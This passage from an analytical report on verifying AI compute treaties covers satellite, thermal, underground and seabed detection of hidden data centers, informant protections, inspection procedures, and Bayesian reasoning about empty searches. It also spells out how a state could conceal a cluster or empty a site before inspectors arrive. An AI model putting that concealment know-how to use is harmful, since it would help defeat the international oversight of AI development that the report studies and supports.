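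In each case the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation's study says that optical imagery is poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, partly because many of the buildings look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a permit, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of one county, found a large patch of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. CIA analysts worked in much the same way at Peng Hsien in 1965.

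A state with an undeclared site would try to suppress the reports and permits that this method relies on. Sites are sometimes found without them, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while studying a Meta one in Ohio. But those were in the same business park as Meta's, and a state would not hide a site in such a place.

### How much of the world's compute outsiders have found

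Open surveys have quickly become more complete. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025. That November, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of global AI compute. By September 2026, the survey covered 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The newest estimate, for December 3, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The survey now includes 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

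The other half of the world's AI compute need not be hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that have opened since 2024 and has not reached many of the rest. The rapid rise from 15 percent suggests that researchers' time has been a bigger limit than the satellites. But the sites Epoch AI leaves out are the ones that matter most to a verifier. It acknowledges that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute, and that range includes both the 38-megawatt cluster and the seven smaller sites that could replace it.

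Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. According to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers in 2023, though most were probably not for AI. Horinger and Zhangbei have a combined 113,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) adds a third site with 123,000. Together, these sites hold about 12 percent of the roughly 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it has now. An intelligence agency could presumably do much better, but the public record does not show how much better.

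### Letting software do the searching

A computer program could examine far more buildings than human analysts can. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial in which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to pick out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the trial does not show whether the program would find any of the seven dispersed sites, which are 6.5 megawatts each. The owners of the data centers in the sample were also not trying to hide them.

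Data centers below 10 megawatts are likely to be harder to identify by satellite because their cooling equipment can look like that of other buildings. A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but a big array of cooling towers, which looks odd on such a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

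Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much as the hit rate when searching a whole country. If the program examined a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for perhaps one hidden site. Analysts could dismiss many of them using sharper images or electricity records, but inspectors might still have hundreds of buildings to visit. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industry.

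### Where the heat goes

A hidden site can do without a sign, a permit or a distinctive roof, but it cannot avoid producing heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which must leave at the same rate. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. To remove 38 megawatts by evaporation alone, a site would need this much water each day:

38,000,000 joules per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,400,000 joules per kilogram ≈ 1,400 tonnes

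A town of about 9,000 people might use as much. A buried pipe 15 centimeters across could deliver it, so the water supply would be hard to see from above, although the local water company would know about it. The alternatives need other things in large quantities:

| Where the heat goes | What 38 megawatts requires | What a satellite might show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation | 1,400 tonnes of water a day | Cooling towers, and vapor in cold weather |
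| Outdoor air | About 36 large chillers, or 3,150 cubic meters of air a second warmed by 10°C | Rows of fans, or large air shafts |
| River water | 1.8 cubic meters a second warmed by 5°C | An intake and outfall, and open water in winter |
| Seawater | Nearly the same flow as river water | An intake and outfall on the coast |

Evaporation carries most of the heat away as moisture, so the towers may be only slightly warmer than the air around them. In cold weather, the moisture condenses into a plume that an ordinary optical satellite can photograph, as at Horinger. Dry cooling produces no plume but makes the equipment and exhaust air warmer. It works especially well in cold regions. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, has more than 200 days a year cool enough for outdoor-air cooling, so a site there could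 use little water for much of the year.

River cooling leaves the faintest trace once the water has mixed. A river carrying 50 cubic meters a second warms by less than 0.2°C. The water at the outfall is much warmer, and in a northern winter it may keep a stretch of the river free of ice.

A thermal satellite could look for the heat directly. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, a building for 29,000 H100s would cover about 5,800 square meters. That is less than one Landsat pixel, so its warmth would blend into that of the surrounding land. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, would capture the same building in about 470 pixels. Many factories are warm too, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center might stand out by staying at nearly the same temperature all day, since its chips run constantly. This is plausible, but the Federation's study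 treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

### Caves and mines

Putting chips underground hides the building, but the same amount of heat still has to be removed. Several companies openly run data centers in old tunnels and mines. Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger in Norway, and the Lefdal data center occupies a former mine elsewhere on the Norwegian coast. Both draw cold water from a fjord. In Pennsylvania, Iron Mountain cools servers in an old limestone mine with water from an underground lake. None of these sites needs rows of fans on a roof, so analysts lose their best means of estimating capacity. They can still see the entrances, the roads leading to them, and the power lines.

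Digging a new cavern also produces a heap of rock. A cavern for 29,000 H100s, with the same 5,800 square meters of floor and a height of 6 meters, would have a volume of about 35,000 cubic meters. If access tunnels, power equipment and cooling double the total, the builders must dig out 70,000 cubic meters. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the heap would be around 105,000 cubic meters. Piled 5 meters deep, it would cover about 2 hectares, or 200 Sentinel-2 pixels. Sentinel-2's free images could show that, and the satellites would pass over about 70 times a year during the digging. A cavern for 5,000 chips would leave about a sixth as much rock, which would still be visible but much easier to mistake for a quarry or a road project.

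If the state reused a mine or a military tunnel, there might be no freshly dug rock to see, and cooling would then be the best clue. Cooling the cavern with outdoor air moving at 10 meters a second would require an intake of more than 300 square meters, or about 18 meters on a side if square, and an outlet of similar size. More likely, the state would pump the heat to the surface in water and release it through fans or cooling towers, or into a river or the sea.

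Analysts can locate underground work more reliably than they can identify its purpose, as the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri showed. Other sensors might help. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. Seismometers can pick up blasting and drilling, but they generally have to be fairly close to detect small-scale work, so an agreement might allow each side to place some in advance. They would do little to detect an existing cavern.

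### Data centers on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model under the sea. Existing underwater data centers are tiny compared with what that would require. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, about 36 meters deep. The Chinese company Highlander has modules on the seabed off Hainan. Its newer site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, but it is not completely underwater.

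A much larger version would be hard to see once it was running. Light fades quickly in seawater, and radar gets almost no echo from anything submerged. Its heat would be little help in finding it. Teague and colleagues calculate that in a current faster than 0.17 meters a second, even 200 megawatts would warm the surface by no more than 0.3°C, about as much as natural variation. A 38-megawatt site would warm it about a fifth as much. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a Korean nuclear plant, but that plant produces about 5,900 megawatts and discharges at the surface.

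Microphones in the water might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that range, the microphones would generally have to be inside the inspected state's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so confirming a suspicion would still require a sonar survey of the seabed.

The building work would be far more conspicuous. The site needs a power cable from shore, and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay a suitable one. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find one that has stopped broadcasting. Repairs would bring more ships. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 29,000 would be interrupted about every hour and three-quarters. Software can work around many failures, but some need a technician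 to replug a cable or clean a connector. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, which is convincing given the repair problem.

### The military complex near Beijing

Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* is a real example of how much an analyst might infer from satellite evidence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

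The Financial Times reported that China was building a high-security military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, with signs of underground construction. Webster thinks the complex is probably a hardened command center but suggests that it might also shelter a huge AI data center. The site has plenty of room, its military purpose would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster has so far found no public evidence of a large AI data center there, but describes the search as preliminary and non-specialist.

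The reported observations are all what one would expect of a command center alone. The site's size is not evidence of a data center, because 29,000 H100s would take up less than a thousandth of it. Webster has a much bigger project in mind, which is easier to test for. A data center to match Colossus 2 would need more than 1,200 megawatts, supplied through several high-voltage lines and large substations. If it were cooled by evaporation, it would use about 45,000 tonnes of water a day. The lake would not hide that much heat well, because lakes around Beijing normally freeze in January and this one would have open water.

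Satellite images would probably not reveal a 38-megawatt cluster at a military complex ten times the size of the Pentagon, because such a complex could draw that much power for ordinary purposes. Webster adds that if China had such a program, it would try to conceal the evidence. It surely would, but the same could be said of every guarded site in every country, and this reasoning misled American analysts about Iraq's aluminum tubes. A new high-voltage substation at the complex, or a lake that stopped freezing, would be a much better reason to ask for an inspection.

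## Informants and on-site inspections

Satellite images have not shown whether the military complex near Beijing holds AI chips, but an electrician who had wired its halls would know. People can also report a site's purpose and who ordered it, sometimes before its roof is built.

### What people know

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know something about an undeclared cluster: the researchers who use it, the officials who approve it, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and the people who handle contracts and payments. Most would see only part of the project. A transformer salesman, for example, might know that a cold-storage warehouse had ordered 40 megawatts of equipment but not know why.

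Missing researchers can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would track where people who used to do restricted AI research now work. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Its counts of contributors to three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, add up to 544, so a secret project that took 200 of these people would leave a conspicuous gap. But a state could recruit less prominent people instead. AI companies also keep more of their research private than physicists did before the war, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence of a secret project than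 it was in 1942.

Inspectors in Syria learned much more from people and documents once the government cooperated, but that took a change of government, which a verifier of AI compute cannot plan on. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons for a decade but could not establish what was missing. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities cooperated. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed experts from the old program and received 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. At least two of the locations may be ones that Syria should have declared. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a team sent in May found dozens of undeclared munitions, including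 bombs and rockets.

### How many people a hidden cluster needs

The table gives a rough estimate for a site with 29,000 H100s. The construction figure is the least certain. Crews at the largest American data centers often exceed 1,000 workers, which suggests a few hundred for a 38-megawatt site in an existing building.

| Work | People | What most of them would know |
|---|---|---|
| Building and fitting out | 400 | Where the site is, and that it is a large data center |
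| Supplying and approving | 100 | An order, a payment or the plan itself |
| Running the site | 100 | Which chips it holds |
| Developing the model | 200 | What the chips are for, but perhaps not where they are |

The last figure reflects the size of recent teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, and the Kimi K2 paper lists 168. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

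If each of these 800 people had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of telling the verifier, the chance that at least one did so would be 55 percent. Project 816 suggests that each person's chance is much lower. About 60,000 soldiers dug that site, and the public heard nothing for decades, which would be unlikely if each soldier's chance of exposing it had been above about 1 in 20,000. With that chance per person, the probability that any of the 800 would expose the cluster is only 4 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because people who work together do not decide independently, but they suggest that a verifier gains more by making it safer to talk than by relying on the project to need a large staff.

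AI systems that do research would shrink the team. If they replaced nine-tenths of the model developers, the total would fall from 800 to 620, and the 55 percent chance to 46 percent. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, overseers, and builders and maintainers of data centers. The drop in percentage understates the loss, because the developers are the ones who could explain what the model can do. But if an agreement makes any large undeclared cluster a violation, an electrician would only need to know a cluster's location to expose it. Baker and colleagues also mention requiring that AI systems that do engineering be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behavior, but the person who removed it could become an informant.

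Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so the sites that are hardest to see from above are also the ones that the fewest people know about.

### Protecting people who talk

Encrypted messages are little help to an engineer whose office is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person visits to a building that the verifier has secured. The state would have to send all the relevant employees, and every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported something.

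During the visit, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work, using a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. An engineer who had trained a model on 30,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 10,000. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their employer if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets.

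Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and think both interviews and whistleblower programs could be ready in less than a year. The draft treaty adds asylum for informants and their families, and safe passage out of the country. Retaliation would violate the treaty, and a confidentiality contract could not stop anyone from reporting. The asylum has some precedent in a 1949 American law, which allowed up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, to settle in the United States if admitting them served national security.

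Money may persuade some people to inform. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their tips help to produce. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone else can confirm. That is wise because informants can lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and his claim became part of the case for the 2003 invasion.

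A repressive state can deter informants by imprisoning them and threatening their relatives. Compulsory visits address this well for the staff of declared companies, because they hide who talked. They do much less for a secret project, whose staff would not be on the list. Baker and colleagues reply that the verifier can compare the list with publications, social media and the normal number of staff for such work, and that anyone sent as an impostor could reveal the deception. But they concede that a state might defeat all of these measures by choosing loyal people and telling each of them very little.

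In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the council in March 2003 that 38 people had been asked for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. None had gone abroad. Protected channels are more likely to reach suppliers, contractors and former employees who have left the country, because the state has less power over them.

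### Rights to enter a suspect site

An informant can tell the verifier where a site is, but inspectors still have to get inside. Arms control has three well-developed procedures for gaining access.

The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, after it had missed Iraq's program, and more than 140 states have accepted it. The protocol gives inspectors access to places that hold no declared nuclear material. The agency also has an older power, under its basic agreements, to carry out special inspections. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the rules for challenge inspections.

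| | Additional Protocol | Special inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine checks at nuclear sites, or an unanswered question about another place | The IAEA finds the state's information inadequate | A member state suspects a violation |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 hours for a building at a site inspectors are already visiting | No fixed period; the IAEA consults the state first | 12 hours before the team lands, then up to 108 hours before it enters |
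| Right to refuse | The state may limit access, or offer another way to settle some questions | The state must agree, but the IAEA's board can demand access | None, but the state can negotiate what inspectors see |
| Record | Regular use | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 | Never used |

A legal right to inspect does not guarantee quick access. In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran, under the Additional Protocol, to let inspectors into two places where the agency suspected past nuclear work. Iran agreed only in late August, seven months later. A state would need about that long to build a secret data center and train a model in it. When the IAEA asked North Korea for access to two suspected waste sites, based partly on American satellite images, North Korea refused and responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

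The challenge inspection is the strongest of these rights on paper. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a requested inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one, although the United States has publicly accused several member states of cheating. A request is an open accusation. It may expose the source of the intelligence, it invites a counter-request, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

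*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites. It also calls the choice of one target questionable. An inspection might well have found nothing after the notice period, but it would have been much easier to justify than an airstrike on a doubtful target. If states would rather bomb than request an inspection, the procedure needs to change before anyone adopts it to verify limits on AI compute.

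### An AI inspection from request to report

Suppose a chip ledger is 30,000 H100e short, and a contractor says a cold-storage warehouse now has hundreds of high-power server racks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes several grounds for closer scrutiny, including computing patterns that do not match declared work, missed reports and credible accounts from third parties. Only third-party accounts are much use against an undeclared site, which files no reports. The draft treaty's standard is "credible information", and the contractor's account would probably meet that standard, because the missing chips and the warehouse's electricity use can support it.

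The accuser could first ask for an explanation. The draft treaty allows five days for a reply, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but the request would warn the owner of a hidden cluster. The accuser could also go straight to the treaty's executive council, which must approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would be far better.

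Once the council approves, the state has 24 hours to open the site, which is long enough to remove many of the chips. If two people with a lift need half an hour to unplug and load a server, removing the 3,600 servers that hold 29,000 H100s would take 3,600 hours of labor. With 150 people per shift, working around the clock, the state could empty the building in a day. A site with 5,000 chips would need only 26 people per shift, and a truck could haul away a container with 100 chips. Under the chemical timetable, which can allow five days, 30 people per shift could clear the large site.

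To keep the state from removing chips during those 24 hours, the draft treaty would have inspectors watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That works only if inspectors are already nearby, so the verifier would need teams stationed in the country. Even if the state does remove the chips, its training run stops, and the chips sit in storage unless it has another building with 38 megawatts of spare power.

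The building and its power equipment would still be there. A transformer for a site of this size weighs tens of tonnes and is full of oil, and removing it along with the chillers and heavy cables would take weeks. Inspectors who found an empty hall could learn a lot from what remained:

| What inspectors check | What would suggest an AI cluster |
|---|---|
| Power feeds | Transformers and cables rated for far more than a cold store needs |
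| Cooling | Dozens of large chillers, or pipes leading to the racks |
| Racks | Circuits for about 40 kilowatts per rack, where an ordinary server rack uses 5 to 10 |
| Cabling | Thousands of fast fiber links between racks, which a bitcoin mine would not need |

Inspectors would also compare the building's inside and outside measurements. Baker and colleagues warn that declared data centers could contain hidden rooms, and suggest that inspectors visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

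*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that periodic data center inspections face no technical obstacle, but they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor sites continuously. It also cites a judgment that the most demanding level of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Inspectors at an undeclared site can do without most of these measures, because they need only establish that the chips are there, or recently were, and can investigate later what the chips computed.

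This also makes it easier to protect secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of managed access, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way. Inspectors at AI sites could count servers without using the computers, so they would not need to see a model's weights or code.

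Military bases are harder to inspect because the building itself may be secret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. This fear is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Daley adds that better AI analysis makes the problem worse, because software that extracts more evidence of cheating from a brief visit also extracts more unrelated secrets.

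Inspectors can reduce the conflict by first checking a base from outside. If they metered the power lines feeding it, measured a draw of less than 2 megawatts, and found no generators or gas supply, they could rule out a cluster of several thousand H100s without going in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. A state that had agreed to this could not defend a cluster on a base as a declared data center in an awkward location.

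The inspection would end with a report. Chemical weapons inspectors must deliver preliminary findings within 72 hours of their return and a final report within 30 days. The draft treaty lets AI inspectors report only information relevant to the agreement. That could be as little as one of three findings: the site has chips, it has no chips but enough power and cooling for a significant cluster, or it has too little power and cooling for one. If inspectors find enough power and cooling but no chips, they should leave a sealed meter on the power feed, because the owner could otherwise bring the chips back the following week undetected.

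### How many inspections a year

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley stresses that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and each side knew that inspections were also chances to spy. They also disagreed on other points, including how to conduct the inspections. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

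The draft AI treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, or about 12 in the seven months that a secret project needs. Whether that is enough depends on the number of suspected sites. If satellite images and electricity records left 200 equally suspicious buildings, one of which held a cluster, 12 inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it. If informants helped cut the list to 20, the chance would be 60 percent. Splitting the cluster among seven of the 200 buildings would raise the chance of finding at least one part to about 36 percent, provided the smaller sites were still on the list.

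A quota also makes inspections less insulting. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side 18 inspections a year, which it could use without accusing the other of anything. The two sides carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because those inspections were at declared bases, where both sides expected them. But an AI agreement could set aside part of its quota for visits that need no stated reason, so the verifier could check an informant's tip without revealing that it had received one.

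If the two sides cannot agree on the number of inspections, they may leave out whatever is hardest to inspect, as their predecessors did in 1963. The draft treaty's commentary cites that precedent when it discusses controlling the largest data centers first and smaller ones later. An agreement that let a large industry keep running under supervision could probably tolerate such a gap, but the exempted sites would be the ones most likely to undermine a complete halt.

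## Combining the evidence into a judgment

In most years, a verifier's inspectors, satellites and informants would find nothing. This could mean that the state is keeping the agreement or that it has hidden its chips well. The verifier cannot be certain which, but it can work out how much finding nothing should raise its confidence that the state is complying.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a verifier starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a state has a hidden cluster. It has four ways to look. If the cluster exists, the chip ledger has a 50 percent chance of exposing it within a year, satellites 20 percent, informants 30 percent and electricity records 40 percent. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is:

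0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168, or about 17 percent

Now imagine 1,000 states in this position. A hundred of them have a cluster, and in about 17 of those the verifier finds nothing. It also finds nothing in the 900 innocent states, if we ignore false alarms for the moment. So of the 917 states where the search came up empty, 17 have a cluster, which is just under 2 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting suspicion and *m* is the chance that every method misses:

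chance after an empty search = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The assumption that the four methods fail independently is optimistic about detection. One security service might guard the building, falsify the meter readings, watch the staff and keep the chips out of the ledger. If it is good at one of these jobs, it is probably good at the others. Suppose that this raises the chance of all four methods missing a cluster from 17 percent to 40 percent. Then 40 of 940 quiet states, or about 4 percent, have a cluster.

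| Suspicion before the search | After an empty search, methods fail independently | After an empty search, methods tend to fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 7% | 15% |
| 50% | 14% | 29% |

Two governments can therefore reasonably disagree after the same search finds nothing. One that thought concealment was 2 percent likely before the search can relax, while one that thought it was 50 percent likely still has good reason to worry.

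The starting suspicion has to be judged from how threatened the state feels, how many chips are missing and what the state has done before. A starting suspicion of ten percent may be too low for a great power. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992.

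Shared failure also limits how much a verifier gains by searching for longer. If each year's search were independent, a second empty year would cut the 2 percent to 0.3 percent. But suppose the 40 percent figure arises because the security service has a 39 percent chance of being good enough to defeat all four methods. A service that good will defeat them next year too, so after a second empty year the chance that something is hidden is still about 4 percent. A verifier in this position gains more from a method that the service cannot reach, such as a foreign supplier's sales records, than from another year of the same four.

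An agency could test its methods on declared data centers. It could withhold the list from its satellite analysts, count how many sites they find, and check whether the electricity analysts miss the same sites that they do. The results would overstate the agency's ability to find hidden sites, since nobody is hiding the declared ones, but they would be better than a guess.

A search that finds nothing should almost never increase suspicion, though some analysts took the lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of guilt in 2002. That reasoning works only if a guilty state is more likely than an innocent one to show no evidence. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. His inference was sound because they would have kept publishing if they had not been working on one.

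### Twenty false suspicions

When at most a few sites hold hidden clusters, even a low false-alarm rate can make most suspicions wrong. Suppose that a verifier screens 2,000 candidate sites, such as warehouses and factories with large power connections, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. That produces about 20 false suspicions. If exactly one site holds a cluster and the screening is sure to flag it, about 1 suspicion in 21 is correct. If there is only a 10 percent chance that such a cluster exists, the chance that a given suspicion is correct falls to about 0.5 percent.

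The draft superintelligence treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the 20 false suspicions alone would use up the quota. Inspectors could make 12 visits during a secret project's seven months, which would give them a 57 percent chance of reaching the real site among the 21 suspected ones.

The verifier could be stricter about what counts as a suspicion, but it would then miss more real clusters. Suppose that each of the four methods wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, independently of the others. If the verifier counts a flag from any one method as a suspicion, it gets about 79 false suspicions and has an 83 percent chance of flagging a real cluster. If it requires flags from two methods, it gets about one false suspicion, but its chance of flagging the cluster falls to 44 percent. An inexpensive second check of each flagged site would be better than a stricter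 rule. For example, metering the power lines outside each flagged building might clear nine in ten of the innocent ones without a request to enter.

The damage to trust is harder to calculate. The inspected state would face about 20 intrusions a year, nearly all baseless, and might conclude that their real purpose was spying. Officials in the accusing state might stop believing their own analysts. Domestic opponents of an agreement can also, as Daley describes, use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more assurance. The false alarm at Kumchang-ri nearly wrecked an agreement, and the one over Iraq's aluminum tubes helped start a war.

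As an easy precaution, both sides can publish the number of false suspicions they expect before inspections begin. If they have agreed that about 20 visits a year will find nothing, the fifteenth empty warehouse is no cause for scandal, and it is not evidence that the verifier is incompetent or that the state has moved its chips.

### Plan A's hidden project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes the most detailed public attempt to quantify a hidden AI project. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development under joint supervision. The six authors recommend this plan but do not predict that it will happen.

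The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They find existing chips by looking for giant data centers and following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Then they move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through these searches.

*Astral Codex Ten* gives the remaining 1.5 percent as a share of China's own chips. The plan's supplement on covert projects uses the world's AI compute instead, so the two sources' percentages aren't directly comparable. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting one year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent range and assumes that the United States also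 does its part competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had the same share in 2029, 1.5 percent of its stock would be about 270,000 H100e, while 1.5 percent of the world's would be 3 million. Anyone who quotes the 98.5 percent figure should say whether it refers to China's stock or the world's. A Chinese verifier would also want the same estimate for the United States, whose larger stock would give it more compute to hide.

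One branch of the scenario follows a hidden project with about 500,000 H100e. That is 0.25 percent of the world's total, but it would fill 17 clusters of 29,000 chips each, a size that would be significant today. The supplement's median estimate when the plan came out was three times as large, at 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection.

The team can tolerate such a large hidden project because it expects the project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. About half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research, so the hidden project has one two-hundredth as much research compute as everyone else. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, go six times slower. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times.

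If we extend that rule to a 200-fold cut, which is further than Larsen claims it applies, the slowdown is about 62 times, with a range of 18 to 120. If the open industry could complete an intelligence explosion in a year, the hidden project would need decades. If the open industry needed only three months, the hidden project would need about 15 years, or 4 to 5 at the pessimistic end of the range. If the hidden project had 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000, that pessimistic figure would fall to about two and a half years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but some plausible inputs give a much shorter time.

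Plan A assumes that China has hidden as much as it can, so it doesn't depend on proving that China has hidden nothing. It aims to finish the work the deal is for before the hidden project becomes dangerous. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors and better monitoring have made both sides confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The decade depends on several assumptions, and most of them are outside a verifier's control.

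| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The United States enforces the deal well, and China starts diverting chips only a year before it | More chips vanish before anyone counts them |
| Company records lead to nearly all older chips | The hidden project starts out larger |
| Progress depends mainly on compute | A small team with a new idea could catch up |
| Regulators slow down the discovery of better algorithms | The hidden project can copy each one, because the deal makes research public |
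| Nobody steals an advanced model or trains a copy on its answers | The hidden project skips much of the work |
| The deal begins before AI systems do most AI research | The hidden project starts near the finish |

The assumption about company records looks weak today. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and even the low estimate is more than a tenth of China's stock. Nobody could trace 98.5 percent of that stock without finding most of the smuggled chips or getting China to declare them. This will become less of a problem as the stock grows, because those chips will be a much smaller share of the total by 2029.

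The assumptions about algorithms are more worrying. The plan gets its gains from more chips instead of better algorithms, because algorithms leak to hidden projects and chips don't. Larsen raises a variant that would limit compute and let algorithms improve instead. This would be easier to enforce, but it would make every hidden chip more useful.

Larsen writes that many of the authors had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Larsen also asks whether governments could tell early on that they had made theft of a model's weights impossible. In the scenario, the governments become confident of this quickly enough to resume scaling in January 2030.

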